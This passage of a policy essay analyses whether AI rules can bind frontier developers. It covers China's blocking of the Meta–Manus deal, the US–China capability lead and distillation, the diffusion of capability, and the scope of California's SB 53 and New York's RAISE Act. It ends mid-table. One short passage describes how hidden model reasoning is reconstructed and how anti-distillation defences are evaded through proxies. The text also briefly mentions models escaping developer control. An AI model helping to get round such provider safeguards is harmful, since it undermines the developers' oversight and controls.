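China has used its powers on a company that had already left. Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the parent company of Manus, in China in 2022 and launched its AI agent in March 2025. In April, the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at nearly $500 million. Gordon (2026) explains in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI and that the US Treasury reportedly examined the funding deal. Moving to Singapore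 offered Manus a way to reduce its exposure to those rules and perhaps to get better chips.

By mid-2025, Manus had replaced its Beijing-centered structure with a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singaporean operating company, according to Zhang (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at the University of Technology Sydney. Manus took 40 core engineers to Singapore and laid off the other 80 employees. But some related companies remained on the Chinese register.

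In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. In January China's commerce ministry began an investigation covering export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. In March the country's main planning agency summoned Xiao and another founder, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

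On April 27 the agency issued a one-line statement prohibiting the acquisition and ordering the parties to withdraw from it, Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports. By then Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore offices, and the earlier investors had received their money. Meta maintained that the deal was legal but complied. By June it had separated the two companies' operations and cut off Manus's access to Meta's internal data, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*.

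Manus announced on August 11 that it would become independent again and delete some of the user data created since late December, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). News followed within days that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban. Xiao told his staff that he expected to return to Singapore soon, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. In October the company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that included Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

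China undid a completed sale between a Singaporean company and an American one. It relied largely on what Manus had left behind in China. The founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them, and Meta also had reason to avoid a fight, because advertisers based in China supplied about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. If the founders had stayed in Singapore and the buyer had earned nothing from China, the order would have been much harder to enforce.

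China didn't reverse Manus's move to Singapore, and regulators reportedly assured the company that its operations there could continue after the separation. Manus also differs from a frontier developer because it runs on Western companies' models (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). A home government would try harder to keep OpenAI than China tried to keep Manus, but a new host country would also try harder to protect OpenAI than Singapore had reason to protect Manus.

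Zhang infers that the Chinese government judges a technology's nationality by where engineers developed it, regardless of where the company is registered. If the United States took the same view of AI models, a developer could remain under American control for years after moving abroad, at least until it had built new models without using its old ones.

China has since expanded its power to keep people in the country. Under border rules that took effect on September 15, 2026, it can bar citizens from leaving if they violate technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). The United States has no comparable power over ordinary researchers, so China can more easily stop founders from leaving. But the United States has far more influence over chips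 and international banking, which makes it better able to keep a company from competing after it leaves.

Strong barriers to leaving may also discourage people from starting companies at home. Gordon suggests that Chinese founders may now set up abroad before they have anything that Beijing wants to keep. American founders could respond in the same way to a strict law combined with a ban on leaving. New developers would then start in other countries while the existing ones stayed.

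### Why a US state cannot do the same

California has no such powers. The US Constitution gives Congress authority over trade between states and with foreign countries, and the Supreme Court has long prevented states from blocking people or goods from leaving. It struck down Nevada's one-dollar tax on every passenger leaving the state by train or stagecoach in 1868, and a West Virginia law that gave residents first claim on natural gas bound for other states in 1923.

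A state can make leaving slightly slower or more expensive. California requires large employers to give 60 days' notice before moving operations 100 miles or more, and a state can demand its subsidies back if the contract allows it. But California refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a laboratory in Austin could legally hire an entire San Francisco team.

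EU countries are in a similar position with respect to each other. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that Poland couldn't require a company to liquidate before moving its registered office to Luxembourg. France could probably do little to stop Mistral from moving to Germany, though it has more power to block a sale to an American buyer.

Federal export controls don't help California keep developers either, because a move to Texas isn't an export. If the burden of a California law outweighed the benefits of being in San Francisco, the state couldn't stop Anthropic's researchers from moving to Austin, and a president who disliked the law might welcome the move.

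## How capability spreads without anyone moving

A government can lose control over frontier AI even if it stops every developer from leaving. Rivals abroad may overtake the developers that its rules slow down (displacement), or the capability may become cheap enough for small companies in dozens of countries (diffusion).

### The claim that China would take the lead

In debates over American rules, the rival is nearly always China. The usual claim is that if the United States slowed down, Chinese developers would carry on at about the same speed and pull ahead once the delay exceeded the American lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to slow frontier development, but he argues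 in an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them.

This reasoning assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers gain a great deal from following American ones and would therefore slow down if American developers did. It concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone and keep its lead.

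ChinaTalk calls this gain "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind another rider. The best-known form is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can also skip research ideas that have already failed elsewhere, and learn the successful ones from papers and gossip, or steal them. Waiting can save money too, because companies that sell new datasets and simulated practice tasks for models at a premium often offer them to other developers months later for much less.

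### How far behind China is

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap was the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4.

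Between Chinese releases, the gap measured this way grows by a day each day. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and no Chinese model had matched its score by mid-December, so the gap was then about eight months. A single new model could have cut the gap sharply in a day, which is one reason estimates made a few weeks apart can disagree.

Newer estimates of the lag between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones range from three to nine months. In July 2026 NDTV reported a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag may since have begun to grow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Mozilla put it at three to six months in September, but tighter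 chip controls and measures against distillation could now stretch it to nine.

ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer than Epoch AI's average, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

Any of these numbers could also mislead as an estimate of how long the leader can slow down before the follower catches up. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now). The seven months are backward-looking, but a slowdown uses up the forward-looking gap. The two are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. A Chinese developer with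 far fewer chips and nothing new to copy would probably take longer.

### Where the seven months come from

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to separate the effect of chips from the effect of copying through distillation. By ChinaTalk's account, it starts from the finding that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. The IFP then estimates, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 reasoning model, that distillation shortens the lead by 6.5 months. That leaves 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lead.

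The close match doesn't confirm the IFP's explanation, because anything else that made Chinese developers more efficient could also have closed half the gap. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, another Washington research group, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

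Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could keep up. It finds distillation the most promising method and tentatively concludes that distillation could make compute go several times as far, but not ten times. 80,000 Hours equates the IFP's estimate of 6.5 months with having four times as many chips, so the two estimates are compatible.

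DeepSeek's experiments show that distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one, but not all of it. DeepSeek used outputs from R1 to train smaller models made by Alibaba. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1, but only 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8% on the science test. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

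Some specialists think distillation explains less than this. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation. Beren thinks distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come when the model then practices on problems whose answers a program can check. China also has plenty of experts who could write training data, and developers there probably distill because it is cheaper than paying them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic has reported had very mixed effects, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that they don't fully explain the quality of Chinese models.

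If distillation doesn't explain the missing six months, Chinese developers may be good at getting more from their chips. They have made important inventions that help with this, such as DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism. But Epoch AI sees no reason to expect them to innovate faster overall. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, so having less of it also slows research. Google and OpenAI produced the largest advances of recent years, and American developers can adopt whatever Chinese developers publish. The IFP's figure is therefore a plausible central estimate, with a wide range around it.

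### What half the compute would cost

The IFP's numbers allow a rough calculation of what a limit on American compute would do. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25 months. For a compute ratio R, the lead from compute alone is

lead = 3.25 × log₂ R months

If American developers gave up half their compute, R would fall from 16 to 8 and the lead from 13 months to 9.75. The lead would shrink by only a quarter because each further step in capability requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

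But nobody observes the full 13-month lead, because copying has already cut it to 6.5 months. The 3.25-month loss comes out of those 6.5 months, and how much is left depends on how the effect of copying changes. The table covers two possibilities, one where copying always removes 6.5 months and one where it always removes half of the lead that compute would give. In both cases the lead can't fall below zero, because copying alone can't put a follower ahead of the leader.

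| American compute given up | Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead if copying is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Three-quarters | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

The last column is probably more accurate, because a follower only a few months behind has less to copy. Either way, the United States could give up half its compute and stay ahead, but giving up three-quarters would risk losing the lead.

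Most proposed safety rules would have a much smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. If that meant 2% less American compute, the formula gives a loss of about three days.

Several things could break this calculation:

- A long restriction is different from a single cut. If American compute stood still while Chinese compute doubled every nine months, the recent worldwide pace, the ratio would fall to 4 after 18 months and to 1 after three years.
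- China could get more chips. Quadrupling its compute would have the same effect on the ratio as the United States giving up three-quarters. Chinese factories are unlikely to supply that soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to shrink to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. The extra chips would have to be largely American, which makes the ratio depend on chip controls.
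- AI could take over much of AI research. A developer with more compute can run more AI researchers, and their discoveries would make the next ones better. Epoch AI judged the effect noticeable but not decisive in April 2026 and expected that to change within a few years. If an American rule banned such research and China continued it, China could make up far more than 3.25 months per doubling.

The danger from automated research is the hardest to quantify, and it matters a great deal because ChinaTalk counts limits on such research among the most representative proposals for slowing down. A ban on automated research could eliminate the lead, while a compute limit that still allowed such research might reduce the lead only slightly.

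### Limiting development and delaying release

ChinaTalk compares limits on inputs and methods with a rule that lets developers keep building but makes them hold back new models for testing. How much followers can copy differs greatly between the two. Under a limit on compute, the best American models arrive more slowly, but Chinese developers can start learning from each one on the day of its release, and they can also learn from all the earlier models. They would therefore close part of the gap in the first months of a slowdown, even if they then slowed down themselves.

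Delaying a release, by contrast, can lengthen the developer's lead. Suppose that a Chinese developer would match a new American model 13 months after its completion by working alone, or 6.5 months after its public release by copying it. If the American developer releases the model at once, its lead lasts 6.5 months. If it waits three months, the lead lasts 9.5 months. With a delay of 6.5 months or more, copying no longer helps, and the lead is the full 13 months. Customers might hardly notice a moderate delay, because the Chinese equivalent would still appear 6.5 months after the American model's release.

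The example exaggerates the benefit of a delay, since spies and departing employees can pass on what they know before a release. A delay would also cost American developers revenue. ChinaTalk expects them to lose business but doesn't expect all of it to go to Chinese competitors.

A delay's greater weakness is that it doesn't slow the growth of capability. It suits a legislature that worries about what the public might do with a model. If the legislature worries instead that developers will lose control of a model inside their own buildings, a delay doesn't reduce the danger and may make it harder for outsiders to see.

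American developers are already trying to reduce copying without delaying anything. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that harvest answers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic says its measures have so far cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI's own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

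These defenses may not last. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is especially hard to protect because when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer sees every action and can tell from the tests which ones worked. The Washington defense think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, the others can distill from its model instead.

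### The case that China would keep going

A supporter of the usual claim can accept this arithmetic and still oppose slowing down, because the uncertainty about what copying contributes is nearly as large as the lead itself, which is about seven months. If Beren is right about distillation, a slowdown would leave China's speed almost unchanged, and the lead would last about seven months. Nobody can test this before slowing down, and if the optimists turned out to be wrong, the United States might have no way to regain the lead, particularly if AI was by then speeding up AI research.

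Chinese developers can also become less dependent on other companies' models, and some want to. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has banned the company's AI division from distilling them. He partly wanted to avoid trouble with Washington, but he also reportedly argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake it. Successfully blocking distillation would push the rest of the Chinese industry the same way. The United States would then have a longer lead at first, but a later American slowdown would do less to slow China.

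These are good reasons not to rely on a long slowdown by one country, but they are weaker reasons against a short one. A Chinese developer that had to replace distilled data, practice tasks and proven ideas with its own would lose time at first, even if it became stronger afterwards. It would also still have a sixteenth of the compute. A restriction that delays American developers by two or three months is therefore unlikely to put China ahead. One that stopped their progress for two years probably would, unless China was also short of chips or had agreed to stop.

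The usual claim also requires saying how large a lead is enough, which its supporters rarely do. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Without a specific figure, any lead can seem too small to justify a slowdown.

### More actors reach the same capability

While the United States and China compete for first place, the price of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of getting more performance from the same compute. The access effect lets more actors afford a given level of capability, and the performance effect gives each actor a better model for the same budget.

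Both effects operate at once. In the paper's example, a company with a very large budget is the first to train a model with "Capability X". After further gains in efficiency, an actor with a moderate budget can train one too, but by then the large company has reached a substantially higher level.

OpenAI released the original GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it scores about 126 on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Two years later, Google published the weights of Gemma 3 27B, which scores about 131 and took a ninth as much compute to train. In the same month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144. A better model than GPT-4 was now free to anyone with a good graphics card, while Google's best model was further ahead than ever. The compute comparison slightly understates what Gemma required, because Google trained it partly on the outputs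 of a larger model, whose own compute isn't counted.

How fast capability spreads this way depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which is in dispute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. An earlier study by researchers at MIT and Epoch, described in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025), found that the compute needed for a set level of language performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023, which is a gain of less than threefold a year. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes sixtyfold a year for developers that are catching up.

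The table shows how long an actor with a fixed budget would need to match today's frontier at each rate.

| Actor's compute compared with the leader's | Need halves every 8.5 months | Sixfold gains a year | Sixtyfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth | 2.8 years | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| One-hundredth | 4.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| One-thousandth | 7.1 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

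The sixtyfold rate is probably too high as a general rule. One reader of the post objected that it depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient beside them. But followers may well progress faster than sixfold, since they, unlike the leader, can distill.

The sixfold rate gives a rough check on the IFP's estimate. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need about 19 months if efficiency were its only source of gains. If its compute also doubled every nine months, it would need about 12 months, close to the IFP's 13.

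Small actors may do worse than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI, some inventions, including the Transformer design behind almost all current language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so the leaders gain more than a university does when such an idea is published. Even so, a capability that only a few companies can afford today will probably be affordable to hundreds within about five years, and models that have it will eventually fall below a fixed compute threshold.

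### Open-weight models

The years in that table apply only to an actor that trains its own model. Anyone who can download a model doesn't need to train one. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, which a small company can rent by the hour. A capability therefore spreads widely as soon as one developer publishes the weights of a model that has it.

For that reason, the most important number for diffusion is how far the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one. This is nearly the same as China's lag, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. If the estimates for 2026 are right, the public can download a model as capable as the best closed one three to nine months later, instead of waiting years for efficiency to improve. An American ban on publishing weights would do little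 to prevent this, since the publishers are mostly in China.

Developers could stop releasing their models openly. Open release earns little, and China's six leading AI companies together take in only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning toward closed models and that Meta had become less committed to open ones, though Baidu had earlier moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success. If every Chinese developer near the frontier closed its best models, the public would depend on weaker developers, and the lag behind the frontier could grow from months to years. The lag would stay short if even one of them kept releasing its best models.

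Distillation then spreads the capability further. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents found that the practice has moved from research into ordinary industry, with government encouragement (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Companies use it to put selected skills into small, cheap models. These models lack the original's full range, but someone who wants a single skill, harmless or harmful, doesn't need the rest.

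### Training spread over many sites

Developers might also learn to train large models without a large data center. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one building or on one campus. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a version from Google DeepMind that also sends the updates in small pieces, at low precision, while training continues. In tests on models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters, it performed about as well as ordinary training.

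Those models are tiny by frontier standards. A trillion-parameter model is 250 times as large as the biggest of them, and good results at small scale often don't carry over to larger models. Clark imagines people continuously training many models on computers all over the world, but the tests are far from showing that anyone could build a frontier model that way.

The method also doesn't reduce the compute required. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which lies between Epoch AI's rough estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4, would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days at typical efficiency. A group of universities or volunteers would still need that many chips, even if they were spread over many sites, and most of the world's AI chips belong to a few hyperscalers. Training over many sites is therefore more useful to a company that already has the chips. It could divide a run among data centers in Texas, Norway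 and Abu Dhabi, which would make it hard to say where the training took place but wouldn't give anyone else the ability to train at that scale.

### The frontier and a dangerous level of capability

Frontier AI development will probably stay concentrated in the United States and China for at least the next few years. Efficiency gains help the leaders too, copying lets followers get close to the leaders but not pass them, and the compute needed to lead keeps growing. The order may change, and a long American restriction could put a Chinese company first, but one or two countries would still lead.

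A dangerous level of capability doesn't stay concentrated. The best current example is Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills. In July 2026, Rob Lee, the chief AI officer of the cybersecurity school SANS Institute, told The Washington Post (*As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*) that a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year. With less than a month left, his prediction looks too early. On Artificial Analysis's index in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese releases were falling short in cybersecurity.

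An error of six months or a year would make little difference to Lee's point. The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable at finding the vulnerabilities behind the June 2026 order, so there was no lag on that task.

A rule meant to keep a given capability out of circulation will therefore probably hold for months, or perhaps a few years if open releases stop. That delay is still useful. In cybersecurity, for example, companies and governments can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers everywhere have a comparable tool, as Anthropic's partners were doing when they got Mythos before the public.

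## Rules tied to the place of development

Even if a government's developers stay in its territory and keep their lead, it still needs a rule that covers them, which is the third premise. The most obvious legal basis is the place of development, meaning that the rule applies because someone builds the model in the territory. But a large company builds a model in several places at once, so the legislature has to decide whether the place that counts is where the chips run, where the company is established or where its staff work.

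### One company in four places

A company might be registered in Delaware, have its headquarters and researchers in San Francisco, and train its models in Texas and Abu Dhabi. Which government has authority over it depends on whether the rule applies where a company is registered, where it has its headquarters or researchers, or where it trains its models.

If people in San Francisco design and direct a training run that takes place in Texas and the United Arab Emirates, a rule based on where training happens would give authority to Texas and the UAE but not to California. This version of the rule is the easiest to avoid, because developers would probably move training first. A company could even avoid it without leaving Texas. If Texas regulated any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations on its territory, the company could split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, doing 9 × 10²⁵ in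 Texas and 6 × 10²⁵ in Abu Dhabi, and neither part would exceed the threshold. To prevent this, Texas would have to count the whole run, including the part it couldn't inspect.

If the rule depends on where the company is established, the definition of "established" determines which state has authority. Delaware does if it means the registered office, and California does if it means the headquarters. A company can move either much more easily than it can move a research team. A federal version of this rule would be much stronger. Congress can regulate what American companies do abroad, so a federal rule could cover the Abu Dhabi run too, and the company couldn't avoid it by moving from California to Texas. The rule would have to include subsidiaries, though, or the company could avoid it by having an Emirati subsidiary train and own the model.

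A rule based on where staff work would give authority to California. Companies would find this rule the hardest to escape, because researchers gain the most from staying near other researchers, but it is also the vaguest. A company with 500 researchers in San Francisco and 200 in London could assign its most heavily regulated model to the London team. California could instead cover any model that anyone in the state helped to build, but the rule would then apply to a Parisian company with one engineer working from home in Oakland.

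### What California's SB 53 covers

California's main law on frontier AI is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of it has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train, a limit known as a compute threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies.

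Read literally, the definition of a frontier developer seems to allow a frontier model to have no frontier developer when two companies share the work. Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The finished model is over the threshold, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has.

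Most of the serious duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of any companies that control it or that it controls, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI takes in that much in about five days and Anthropic in about three. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products to sell would fall below the threshold, however large its models.

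A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
- summarize its risk assessments, and the role of any outside evaluators, when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from using its models internally;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

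"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses. Like large developers, they must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers.

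None of these requirements limits what a developer may build, and they cost too little to give any developer a reason to move. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A large developer that breaks the rules, including its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, although their employees can still sue over retaliation.

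Developers also have little to gain under SB 53 by moving, because its text applies whether or not a developer has an office, an employee, a data center or a customer in California. Read literally, it covers Moonshot in Beijing as soon as Moonshot trains a large enough model.

In practice, other law has to supply the link to California. A court needs authority over the company being sued, and in general a plaintiff can sue a company over any matter only in the states where it is "at home", usually those where it has its registered office and its headquarters. The example company is at home in Delaware and California, so California's attorney general could sue it in San Francisco over a model trained in Abu Dhabi. Moonshot is at home in neither state, so the attorney general could sue it in California only over a dispute connected with something it did or sold there.

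If the example company moved its headquarters and researchers to Austin but kept its Californian customers, the text of SB 53 would still cover it. In the stay-or-leave model, C′ would be nearly as large as C. But California's courts presume that a state law doesn't apply to events outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it does. A company in Austin could therefore argue that California has no say over how it uses a model inside its Texas offices.

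### The scope clause in New York's RAISE Act

The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, from the New York State Senate, copies most of SB 53's definitions but adds a condition that SB 53 lacks. It covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly within the state. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

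| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Stated link to the state | None | The model is developed, deployed or operating there, even in part |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Revenue line for most duties | $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
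| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, plus a share of the program's costs |

The scope clause covers models that are either developed or offered in New York. The example company builds nothing in New York, but the act would cover its model once New Yorkers could use it. It would also cover the model if the company opened a ten-person office in Manhattan that helped to train it. If the company built a model in San Francisco and used it only there, California's law would apply but New York's would not. This difference matters because developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

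### How far a state's law can extend

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere with such trade in certain ways even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly bans protectionism. For example, Texas couldn't tax Californian models to help developers in Austin.

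Companies have long argued that the doctrine also stops a state from controlling business beyond its borders. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018, California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of whole pork in the state if the breeding pigs lived in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2%. They asked the Court for a nearly automatic ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states.

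The court refused, and the four justices who partly dissented agreed on this point. The majority observed that many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere, such as income taxes that lead some companies to relocate and environmental laws that often decide where companies build factories. A state AI law therefore isn't unconstitutional merely because it changes how a Texas company trains its models or makes a California company want to leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the decision as narrowing the doctrine in general.

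Two limits on state laws remain. In a footnote, the majority distinguished Proposition 12, which covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California, from an older Illinois law that directly regulated deals made wholly outside Illinois by people with no connection to the state. Courts can also still strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six of the nine justices supported keeping that test, although the pork producers lost under it.

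This gives California firm authority to enforce SB 53 against a developer based in San Francisco. The state probably also has authority over an Austin company's releases if the company chooses to sell to Californians. The duty to report on internal use is harder to justify for the Austin company, because an unreleased model never enters California. The state could answer that a catastrophe caused by such a model might still harm people in California. The attorney general would almost certainly lose a case against a developer with no staff, offices or customers in the state.

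New York's scope clause excludes that last case. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the clause could protect the act from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause. California may have lost little by omitting such a clause, since courts can impose the same limit case by case, but the omission left developers outside the state less certain of their duties.

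State rules on release are also easier to defend in court than state rules on training. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of a state's internet law should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state its users are in. AI companies usually can, so they could withhold a model from Californians and sell it to everyone else. But training a separate model for each state would be too expensive, so a strict Californian limit on training would in effect set the rule for the whole country unless developers gave up the Californian market. A court weighing the law's burdens against its benefits would find that harder to accept.

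### How a compute threshold loses its object

A rule tied to the place of development can stop covering the frontier even if every developer stays there. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used far less than 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

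In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many of its later models still seem to be under SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold. The law's main duties may therefore not apply to most of Anthropic's new models, even though its researchers are still in San Francisco and no foreign rival has overtaken the company.

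SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold, so some of the models could exceed it if Kaplan's figure leaves that stage out. For instance, a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations of initial training and another 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would be covered.

Anthropic could also remain a frontier developer while most of its models fall outside the law. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a single model above the threshold is enough. But the duties to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report incidents apply only to frontier models. The whistleblower rules would continue to apply for longer, because they protect employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose models, including small ones.

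The threshold weakens because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed after t years for a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

The requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The table also shows the slower estimate from the earlier discussion of diffusion, that the requirement halves every 8.5 months.

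| Years after the threshold is set | Compute needed, slower estimate | Compute needed, sixfold a year | Original compute that 10²⁶ now matches, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
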